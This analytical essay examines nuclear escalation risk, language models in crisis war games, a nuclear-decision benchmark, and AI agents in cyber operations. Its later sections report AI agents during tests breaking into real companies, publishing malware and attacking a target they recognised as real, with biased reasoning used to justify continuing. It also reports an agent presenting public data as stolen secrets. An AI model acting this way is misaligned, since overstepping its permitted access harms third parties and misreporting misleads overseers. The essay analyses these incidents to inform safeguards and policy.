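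According to *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019), Schneider wrote that researchers were coming to agree that cyberattacks are not unusually escalatory. That conclusion may not extend to attacks on nuclear command systems. A government that loses a power station knows roughly what it has lost, but one that finds an intruder in its launch network may not know whether it can still retaliate. If officials assume that the other side will treat such an intrusion like any other hack, they will be more willing to order it.

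### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation with its Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", which went into service in 1985. Once leaders switched it on in a crisis, it would use radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could no longer communicate with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to officers in a protected bunker, who could send up rockets to broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

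Perimeter was only semi-automatic, because people had to switch it on and other people had to launch. It may also have made Soviet leaders less hasty, since a leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait to see whether a warning is false. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system still existed, and Medvedev mentioned it to Trump in 2025.

The need for a real explosion was an important safeguard. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. A Soviet computer program called VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials gave it selective data that confirmed their suspicions, and its results contributed to a nuclear scare during a NATO exercise that year.

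In 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build an AI system with responses decided in advance, because new weapons leave leaders little time (discussed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019). ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview, suggests that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. One reason might be that the United States keeps more submarines at sea than Russia, where they are hard to find, so its ability to retaliate depends less on quick decisions in the capital.

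### A threat made by a machine

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not use the system to win concessions. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) considers what might happen if a state advertised such a system. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Likewise, fear of suicide would not stop a computer from carrying out a nuclear threat.

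The published version of *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea on people in Britain. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that Putin had given the order.

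In September 2023 the researchers surveyed 800 members of the public. Those who read about the automated threat thought a Russian nuclear attack was about 12 percentage points more likely if NATO defied Putin than the other group did, and an accidental launch 13 points more likely. About 20 per cent of them strongly opposed defying him, compared with 11 per cent of the other group. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent of respondents supported defying Putin, depending on which version they read.

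The wording may have exaggerated the contrast by stressing that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The researchers removed that sentence and surveyed about 1,060 more people in February 2024. The automated threat was still more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 the researchers put both versions to 117 British members of parliament. On average the MPs thought there was a 39 per cent chance that Russia would carry out its threat in each version, so automation did not make the threat more believable. But they were about 9 points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or thought it would be easier to justify backing down to voters. The MPs' answers are the most relevant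 to policy, but the sample is small, and people who see both versions may guess what the researchers are looking for.

The imaginary Russian system is far more dangerous than Perimeter because it responds whenever its sensors appear to detect a conventional attack. A false alarm like the one in 1983 could set it off. Its threat is also much clearer than most real Russian threats. In the 2025 version, Schwartz and Horowitz found that explicit nuclear threats were more believable and effective than ambiguous ones, whether or not a machine was in charge. Most of Russia's threats over Ukraine have been closer to the ambiguous kind, so the experiment probably does little to explain why Western governments delayed sending weapons.

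Military use of AI does not necessarily frighten an opponent. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 whose players had at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, and this had no observable effect on their strategies. They were considering AI across a rival's whole security system, which is much less alarming than a computer with authority to launch.

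### Language models in crisis games

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, is the best-known early comparison between language models and people. OpenAI models of the time and teams drawn from 214 national security experts played the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The humans and models agreed on much, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices shifted with details of the scenario. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, so the models were poor stand-ins for leaders with different temperaments. The game had no nuclear options, and the models are now obsolete.

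In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead opposing nuclear-armed states through 21 games. According to War on the Rocks, each model had to reflect on the situation, forecast what would happen and then act, over many turns. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. Threats were more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side yield. Models under pressure reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew.

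The models also differed from one another. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated much further when it faced a deadline. If real leaders behaved this way, a long record of restraint would be a poor predictor of how they would act in a crisis with a deadline.

It's unclear why the models never conceded. Fear of overthrow can't be the reason, because they had no office or life to lose. They may have learned this from writing about strategy, or the game's setup may have encouraged it. War on the Rocks notes that commentators have drawn broad and opposing conclusions from Payne's study, including that AI will inevitably create dangerous new paths to escalation. Twenty-one games between three models can't support a claim that broad.

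*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* has a much larger sample but a simpler task. In each of its 76 escalation scenarios, a model advises a nuclear-armed state and chooses one of five actions: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear use. In one scenario, an enemy has destroyed half of the state's nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes. The researchers gave each prompt to eight models five times and shuffled the order of the answer options. The table shows how often each model chose the nuclear options and how often it gave the same answer all five times.

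| Model | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Same answer all five times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | Less than 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% |

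These rates differ greatly from Payne's 95 per cent partly because Payne counted whole games in which either side used a nuclear weapon at any point, while the benchmark's rates are based on single answers. A player with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon in each independent decision would have about a 45 per cent chance of using one at least once in 30 decisions. The rest of the gap could come from the scenarios, or from facing an opponent that also escalates.

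The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent they chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. About 78 per cent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts with such mixed answers, so its high rate of nuclear choices is partly noise. Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

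### Which state the model advises

The researchers varied only the name of the state in each scenario. The next table gives the share of answers in which a nuclear threat or nuclear use was chosen.

| State advised | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Korea | 31.1% | Claude, 13.8% | GLM, 55.0% |
| Pakistan | 19.9% | ERNIE, 8.9% | GLM, 34.6% |
| Russia | 16.9% | Llama, 10.8% | GLM, 28.1% |
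| France | 16.8% | ERNIE, 9.0% | GLM, 26.6% |
| United Kingdom | 13.8% | ERNIE, 8.5% | GLM, 22.4% |
| China | 12.3% | ERNIE, 6.4% | GLM, 19.6% |
| India | 11.2% | ERNIE, 6.0% | GLM, 16.3% |
| Israel | 11.2% | Claude, 7.1% | DeepSeek, 18.0% |
| United States | 9.6% | Llama, 5.5% | GLM, 12.6% |

This ranking mostly measures reputation, because the models learned about these states from public writing, including their declared doctrines. North Korea and Pakistan, which threaten early nuclear use, come first, while China and India, which have pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, come near the bottom. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers about China mentioned its no-first-use policy. The ranking fits the idea that states with different doctrines accept different risks, but it isn't independent evidence that their reputations are accurate. North Korea's leaders, for example, have stepped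 back in several crises.

The benchmark's extra sentences come closest to testing the effect of fear. The researchers sometimes added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike. These sentences raised the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant effect on the other five models. The researchers never used the survival sentence alone, so the increase might come from the mention of a nuclear strike. The survival sentence also described a threat to the country rather than a leader's fear of losing power.

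The language of the prompt can also affect a model's choices. The benchmark's review of earlier research cites Touchent, who found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

The benchmark has no human players to compare with its models, and Payne's models played against each other. Lamparth and colleagues' study is the most direct comparison of people and AI systems, but it used old models and did not involve nuclear weapons. The assumption in the ChinaTalk interview that AI systems are more trigger-happy than people in war games may be true, but the evidence is limited. In the second scenario of *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 9 per cent of human teams used nuclear weapons, while the benchmark's models chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. The scenarios were different, so these figures do not show that people are the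 more dangerous players.

### What players can't tell us

Players in a game don't fear death or overthrow, so disaster (D) and the cost of conceding (c) in the critical-risk formula are both imaginary for them. One player in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal", but this happened only in the game. The lack of real stakes could make players bolder than real leaders, or more cautious, because a player gains nothing by using a nuclear weapon and may look foolish in front of colleagues. These games can show how beliefs about technology affect decisions, but they can hardly test the claim that leaders take risks to save themselves.

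Answers to hypothetical questions can be odd. In the British survey, an MP who believed the average estimate of 39 per cent and still wanted to defy Putin would have to think that abandoning Estonia was almost two-fifths as bad as a nuclear attack on European countries, including Britain. Some MPs may think so, but others probably gave a number without working out what it implied. Americans can also be surprisingly willing to approve nuclear strikes in surveys. Scientific American reports research in which support rose with the number of American soldiers a strike would save, but some people supported a strike even when the question gave no number.

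The samples are mostly Western. About 71 per cent of the players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* were American. It also had sessions in Norway, Thailand and Argentina, none of which has nuclear weapons. The Monkey Cage reports that war-game players standing in for Beijing preferred to wait and gather intelligence, but they may not act as Chinese leaders would. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis of 162 paired experiments which found that elites and the public usually respond to experimental changes in similar ways. This gives some support for applying a public survey to MPs, but much less for applying it to Russian generals or North Korean party officials.

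The best reply to these objections is that there are no field data on nuclear use between nuclear powers. The only nuclear attacks in war were against Japan in 1945, and Japan had no nuclear weapons. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the Kargil war is the only direct conflict between nuclear-armed states to meet a standard statistical threshold for war, and the fighting of May 2025 was far less deadly. Schneider and colleagues add that nobody has a large set of cyberattacks on nuclear command to study, and that any real ones are probably secret. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues that governments should fund more experimental war games to see how people behave under pressure before a real crisis.

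The shortage of data is a good reason to run these experiments, but it doesn't make their numbers accurate. Differences between randomly assigned groups are more trustworthy than the rates themselves. The finding that a cyber exploit emboldens people is a plausible warning for any government, because the effect depends on overconfidence, which is hardly unique to the West. The 21 per cent rate of nuclear use among teams with only the exploit is almost no guide to how often a real cabinet would use nuclear weapons.

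## How risk tolerance bears on AI-enabled cyber operations

The players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* could choose whether to attack a neighbour's nuclear command system, but an AI agent could get into one without anyone choosing it as a target. Governments already use AI agents to spy, and in 2026 several AI models broke into real companies during tests that were supposed to be simulations.

### What AI agents have done so far

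In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic found hackers using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers picked about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. At the busiest times the AI sent thousands of requests, often several a second.

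The AI also sometimes invented passwords or presented publicly available information as secrets it had stolen. Such errors waste a spy's time, but they would matter much more if an officer relied on the AI to report whether a military network was connected to nuclear forces.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), this way of working has since spread to every kind of attacker the company investigates. In one case, a suspected Russian espionage group planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, and defence and intelligence bodies. AI agents ran much of the operation, and the human operator stepped in mainly to adjust their instructions. Russian services spied on such targets long before they had AI, but states are now sending AI agents into military organisations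 during a war that involves nuclear powers.

The 2026 test incidents reveal more about how agents go wrong. In July, OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to get the solution to an internal test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service. According to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, the testing company Irregular had given the model internet access by mistake. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems that May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the testers had invented a target company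 that happened to share its name with a real one. Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real.

Anthropic's analysis is the most detailed and covers four incidents. Testers had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and it used one of those systems to reach a real company's database. Anthropic first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. After closer study, it blamed what it calls recklessness and biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued,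 and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, is probably the most worrying case for nuclear risk. It correctly identified its target as a real company but attacked anyway. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and it could reach the company's systems. An agent sent into an enemy's air-defence network could treat a connected missile-warning system as a permitted target for the same reason. However, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it lacked permission, so clear limits help.

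It is hard to say how often a military agent would make such a mistake. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other incident as serious, but most of those models presumably had no outside systems to attack. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, partly because its products include safeguards against hacking. An intelligence agency would have to remove those safeguards to use the model at all, so the tests are a better guide to military agents than to commercial ones. But an agency would presumably tell its agent which systems to leave alone, which these testers had not done.

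### Why cyber operations have seldom led to war

States have been hacking one another for decades, and no known cyberattack has started a war. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* finds strong evidence that cyber operations have generally not led to larger, traditional conflicts. There is little sign that spying on networks caused escalation during a decade of rivalry between the United States and China, or in the cyber operations between the United States and Russia. Even NotPetya led only to sanctions and indictments.

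Some of the reasons are political. Governments know how much they could lose in a war with a nuclear power, and they usually have time to talk before an incident escalates. War on the Rocks adds that rivals have roughly learned each other's limits, and that fear of retaliation keeps them from attacks that might kill people.

Hacking can also give a leader an alternative to using force. In a 2019 brief summarised by the Institute for Defense Analyses, Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano concluded from their study of rival states that cyber operations had tended to give great powers "escalatory offramps". After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, for example, President Trump called off air strikes on the country, and American hackers reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead.

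Other explanations concern the technology. Jacquelyn Schneider reviews several in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue that hacking is a clumsy tool for coercion because software flaws are hard to exploit and access is hard to keep. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay each stress that the physical effects of hacking are usually limited. Lindsay and Joseph Nye suggest that states hold back partly because civilian and military networks depend on each other, so an attacker can hurt itself.

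AI agents would leave the political reasons for restraint mostly intact, because nuclear war would be just as terrible if a machine had done the hacking. The technical reasons are more likely to weaken. If agents can easily find flaws and maintain access, the difficulty that Borghard and Lonergan describe will restrain states less. Human operators have also been able to pause or call off an operation, but they have fewer chances to do so when an agent works for a day or more between human decisions.

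The good record may also be a poor guide to crises. An Atlantic Council publication argues that no empirical evidence supports extending it to militarised crises, when leaders are under pressure and more likely to see ambiguous events as threats. *The Escalation Inversion* agrees that a serious crisis could reverse the usual pattern. When war seems likely, a government may want to use its cyber weapons early, because they work best as a surprise, and its opponent will be less willing to see their use as a way of releasing tension. The May 2025 crisis is some evidence against this view, since India and Pakistan both carried out hacks while exchanging missiles and still stopped fighting after four days. But their known hacks were crude, and none is known to have affected nuclear command.

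### How nuclear networks became entangled

A hacker who attacks a conventional network can damage nuclear forces only if the two are connected, and such connections have become more common. Schneider explains that for most of the nuclear age, a few satellites watched for missile launches and seldom did anything else. Losing one would have been disastrous, but nobody fighting a conventional war had much reason to attack it.

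Modern sensors send digital data that many users can share, so the same satellite or aircraft may support nuclear warning and a conventional air campaign at once. Software combines the data at a few large processing centres, which makes the system better able to survive the loss of any single sensor. But an enemy would want to disable those centres in a purely conventional war, and leaders also use them to learn whether nuclear missiles are on the way.

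Schneider argues that the danger depends on whether a network relies on a few large hubs and whether nuclear and conventional functions share it.

| | A few large hubs | Many small nodes with several routes between them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Shared with conventional forces** | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| **Separate from conventional forces** | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Hardest to disable, but slow and expensive |

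Separate networks would make an AI agent less likely to enter nuclear systems by accident, but if those networks relied on a few hubs, an enemy planning a first strike would know what to attack.

Schneider considers attacks on data more dangerous than attacks that shut a system down. If operators find that someone has altered a little of their information, they may distrust all of it. An AI agent could cause this without planning to deceive, for instance by deleting or changing records to cover its tracks. Officers who found the changes during a crisis would not know what else was wrong.

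Public information about weaknesses in nuclear command systems is patchy. American commanders have described the cyber threat to their own system as fairly minimal, partly because much of the equipment is too old to connect to anything. But the United States is replacing that equipment with systems that share more data. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2017 that investigators in the 1990s had found a flaw that might have let outsiders send launch orders to American submarines in the Atlantic. In October 2010 a launch centre in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes. A hardware fault caused the outage, but officers could not have known that at the start.

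### From cheap hacking to a nuclear crisis

In March 2026 researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, described how AI agents could cause a nuclear crisis that nobody wanted, an argument they summarised in Just Security. What they call highly autonomous cyber-capable agents could run by themselves an operation that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and costs at least a million dollars. The researchers thought such agents might be possible by 2028 to 2030 if trends continued. Existing models are some way short of that, although the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

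Breaking into a military system and preparing to disrupt it takes skilled people a long time, so states attempt it selectively. If AI agents reduce the time and skilled labor required, states will attempt it more often, and each attempt is another chance of hitting the wrong system.

Reliability is the next concern. Engineers can read a worm's code and work out much of what it will do, though the GRU still misjudged NotPetya. They can't read an AI model in the same way, and an agent makes new decisions in new surroundings. The researchers worry that states will be too confident in their predictions, or that fear of falling behind a rival will lead them to use agents they don't trust. They published this before most of the year's incidents came to light. Anthropic's experience supports them, because its tests before release gave no warning that its models would behave so badly.

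Because of entanglement, an agent that goes too far in a military network may reach a system that detects missiles or carries launch orders, so such an error could have nuclear consequences that it would not have in a bank's network.

A state that discovers an intrusion has to guess its purpose. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of a possible crisis between the United States and China, points out that intrusions that prepare an attack are difficult to distinguish from espionage. Some scholars think a state might use force after discovering such an intrusion, while others find little evidence that hacking affects conflicts. The first view is strongest where nuclear systems are involved, because leaders who wait for certainty may lose the ability to retaliate.

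A Russian land-based missile would take about 25 minutes to reach the United States, and leaders who suspect that someone has tampered with their warning system may feel they have no longer than that to decide. Diplomacy could clear up most hacking incidents within days, but leaders might act before then.

The researchers compare three routes by which an agent's operation could lead to a nuclear crisis:

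| Target | What AI agents would add | The researchers' judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian systems, such as banks and hospitals | More severe disruption | States would probably have time to calm things down |
| Physical infrastructure, such as ports and power grids | More destructive attacks | A state willing to do this has probably already prepared for war |
| Military systems entangled with nuclear command | More operations and more accidental spillover | The most dangerous, because there may be no time to clarify what happened |

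They are probably right about which route is the most dangerous, but wrong about infrastructure. Russian hackers attacked Polish heating plants in December 2025 without any sign that Russia was ready for war with NATO. A state that expects only sanctions in response can attack infrastructure quite casually. Some power grids also supply military bases, so this route could merge with the third.

The researchers think two things determine which states are most likely to cause such an accident. One is visibility, or how well a state understands which of its adversary's systems support nuclear forces. They expect the United States and China to have good visibility because of their intelligence services. The other is willingness to accept escalation risk. They single out Russia for this, despite its good knowledge of American and NATO nuclear forces, because of NotPetya and its nuclear threats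 over Ukraine. Both are weaker evidence than the researchers suggest, but it is still useful to separate knowledge from willingness because they affect the danger in different ways.

### Counting the risk

A rough formula separates them. Let N be the number of operations a state runs against a rival's military systems in a year, s the chance that any one of them reaches a system connected to nuclear forces, and m the chance that the rival notices and takes it for preparation for an attack. Then

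yearly risk ≈ N × s × m

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a state runs 200 operations a year, each with a 0.005 chance of straying (s), and each stray has a 0.01 chance of being misread (m). The risk is 200 × 0.005 × 0.01, or 1 per cent a year. If AI agents let the state run three times as many operations, and each is twice as likely to stray, the risk rises to 600 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 6 per cent a year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such misreading rises from about 10 per cent to about 46 per cent.

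That is the risk of a dangerous misunderstanding, and most misunderstandings would not end in war. If one in a hundred did, the yearly risk of nuclear war would be 0.01 per cent before AI agents and 0.06 per cent after.

Tolerance for risk affects the three terms very unevenly.

| Term | What it depends on | What a more risk-tolerant attacker would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N, operations | Cost and the supply of skilled people | Approve more operations against military systems |
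| s, spillover | The rival's entanglement, the attacker's knowledge, the agent's reliability | Test less and give agents wider limits |
| m, misreading | The rival's fears, alert level and doctrine, and the timing | Carry on hacking during a crisis |

Most of m is outside the attacker's control. Because of North Korea's automatic-strike law, an intrusion into its command system could be dangerous however cautious the intruder was. The attacking state's reputation may also matter. American officers would probably be more alarmed to find a Russian intruder than an Indian one, partly because Russia has spent years talking about nuclear war.

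The critical-risk formula shows when risk tolerance would change a decision. In the example, each operation carries a one-in-two-million chance of nuclear war before AI agents and one in a million after. Suppose a leader values an operation at v = 1 and loses nothing by calling it off (c = 0). If the leader rates the harm from nuclear war at D = 1.5 million, their critical risk is about one in 1.5 million, so they would approve the operation before AI agents and reject it after. A leader with D = 100,000 would approve it in both cases, and a leader with D = 10 million would reject it in both.

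This assumes the leader knows the true risk. If hackers understate the chance that their agent will stray by a factor of ten, a leader who would otherwise refuse the operation may approve it. The players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* were overconfident in much the same way.

The formula also hides how much timing matters. Suppose m is 0.1 during a four-week crisis and 0.003 for the rest of the year. If the state spreads its 200 operations evenly, the yearly risk is still about 1 per cent, but nearly three-quarters of it comes from those four weeks. If the state runs half of the same 200 operations during the crisis, the risk rises to about 5 per cent. A state that concentrates its operations in crises could therefore be more dangerous than one that runs far more operations in quiet years.

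Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) use similar formulas in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* to study how smaller wars could draw in great powers. They present the formulas as a way to find out which terms matter most, not as estimates of the risk. They also warn that multiplying terms can mislead when the terms affect one another, as they do here. Raising N could raise m, because a rival that finds many intruders may become more suspicious of each one. It could also lower m, if officers got so used to finding AI agents in their networks that they stopped worrying about them.

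### Could AI agents make hacking safer?

AI agents might be more precise than the programs they replace. A worm copies itself wherever it can, but an agent could read the documents on a network, recognise that it had reached a nuclear system, and leave. If agents could do on their own the work that took Stuxnet's developers years, they would ease the trade-off between speed and control that Maschmeyer describes, and s would fall.

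The test incidents give this idea mixed support. Gemini stopped when it recognised real companies, and so did one of Anthropic's models. But when Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the episode, it continued its attack most of the time. Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and did not stop. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, against about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. It is reasonable to expect further improvement, but 30 per cent is far too high for anything near a nuclear system.

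Defenders will have AI agents too, which could reduce the number of successful intrusions, but the effect on escalation is less clear. In the formula, m combines the chance that the rival finds the intruder with the chance that it then assumes the worst. If better tools double the chance of detection, m also doubles unless the tools help officers work out what the intruder was doing. Finding intruders in a quiet year still helps because it removes some who might otherwise be discovered in a crisis. The researchers expect attackers to gain first, because a criminal or a spy can tolerate an unreliable tool more easily than a power station operator can.

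AI could also make intrusions harder to attribute. An agent could imitate another group's habits, such as its language and working hours, much more easily than a team of people could. If agents become widely available, criminals and volunteers will run them too, and few of them know or care which systems support nuclear forces. That would make the misplaced blame that Acton warned of more likely.

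The two factors also suggest that a cautious state could be as dangerous as a bold one if it knows little about its rival's networks. Suppose a cautious government runs only 50 operations a year, but its intelligence is so poor that s is 0.02. Its yearly risk is 50 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 per cent, the same as that of the state with 200 operations and better intelligence. The same danger exists with ordinary weapons, as in Ukraine's attack on the Armavir radar. A cautious state with poor intelligence would reduce the danger more by improving its intelligence than by becoming more cautious.

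The most serious objection is that competition may wear down restraint in every country, making the differences between them matter less over time. Kempkey and colleagues list eroding norms and shrinking decision time among the ways AI could make great-power conflict more likely, and expect smaller wars to speed up military competition in AI. In the critical-risk formula, competition raises c. Suppose the most cautious leader in the earlier example (D = 10 million) came to think that abstaining would leave the country badly behind, so that c = 20. The critical risk would rise from one in 10 million to about one in 480,000, and this leader would now approve operations that looked too dangerous before, even though neither the leader's fear of nuclear war nor the danger of the operations had changed.

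This pressure may have limits. The researchers suggest that the United States and China might decide against fully autonomous agents, because the agents are unreliable or because any lead would last only a few months. They might instead use AI for separate tasks and keep people in charge of the overall operation. The White House's promise to adopt agentic AI rapidly suggests less restraint, but it doesn't settle how much freedom the agents will have. A government can use AI to compete aggressively and still keep it away from systems the government doesn't understand.

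### Rules, and who would keep them

The researchers consider a complete ban on highly autonomous cyber agents unrealistic and propose narrower rules instead. Past attempts at cyber arms control have achieved little, and governments have not reached a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons.

The most important recommendation is that states should promise not to use autonomous agents against nuclear command, control and communications systems. This would stop deliberate attacks if every state kept the promise. But the danger described comes mainly from accidents, and a state can't steer its agents away from systems it has not identified. To make the promise work, a government would have to tell its rivals which of its networks to avoid, which few would want to do. A broader promise to keep agents out of whole categories of military networks would be safer, but states would give up much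 of what they want the agents for.

Another proposal would require a president or minister to approve high-risk operations on the basis of a written risk assessment. People would monitor any agent meant to cause physical damage and be able to stop it, legislators would receive secret briefings, and staff would have a protected way to report agents that misbehaved. These measures could reduce both N and s. They would work best in countries where officials already need permission for covert action. Russia has gained from being able to deny what its hackers and volunteers do, and a signed approval would make denial harder. Approval also can't guarantee control, because an agent may make thousands of choices after the leader has signed.

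In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment does not stop an AI agent from getting into a warning system, but it makes a machine on the other side less likely to launch in response, which reduces the chance that a misreading ends in war. It required little of the United States or China, since neither is known to have wanted to hand that decision to a machine. Russia, which has Perimeter, and North Korea, which has its automatic-strike law, did not take part.

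States have a poor record of keeping such promises. In the summer of 2015, a group of government experts at the United Nations, including Russians, Chinese and Americans, agreed that states should not damage critical infrastructure in violation of international law. That December, Russian military hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine. If American hackers did black out Caracas, the United States would also have trouble claiming a clean record. The norm had little effect because breaking it was useful and the penalties were light.

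A rule against interfering with nuclear command might do better, even with a government that practises brinkmanship. An AI agent that enters a warning system unnoticed raises the risk of war without frightening anyone, so it brings no concessions. Russia's notice to Washington before the Oreshnik strike fits this reasoning. But a government could also let others know that its agents were hard to control, which would be close to Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who wanted that effect would have no reason to sign the rule. A leader who expected an attack on the regime might also want to remain free to disable the enemy's command system first.

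Existing agreements are a better model for handling accidents than for preventing them. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended their emergency communications link to cover serious cyber incidents, but in November 2024 the Kremlin said the link was not in use. An agreement on AI agents would have to go further, because the state that sent an agent might need to admit sending it, explain its purpose and shut it down. A government that denies its ordinary hacking would find that difficult, and its rival might not believe the explanation.

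If the invented numbers are even roughly right, the most valuable rule would be a pause in operations against military networks during a crisis. If the 200 operations were spread evenly over the year, about 15 would fall in the four weeks of crisis, and cancelling those would remove nearly three-quarters of the yearly risk. States could adopt this rule without signing a treaty or revealing anything about their networks. However, military commanders want information most in a crisis, and a rival could not verify the pause. The pause would also do nothing about agents and hackers already inside the networks. Hackers like Volt Typhoon can stay hidden for years, so an intrusion that began in a quiet year can still be discovered during a crisis.
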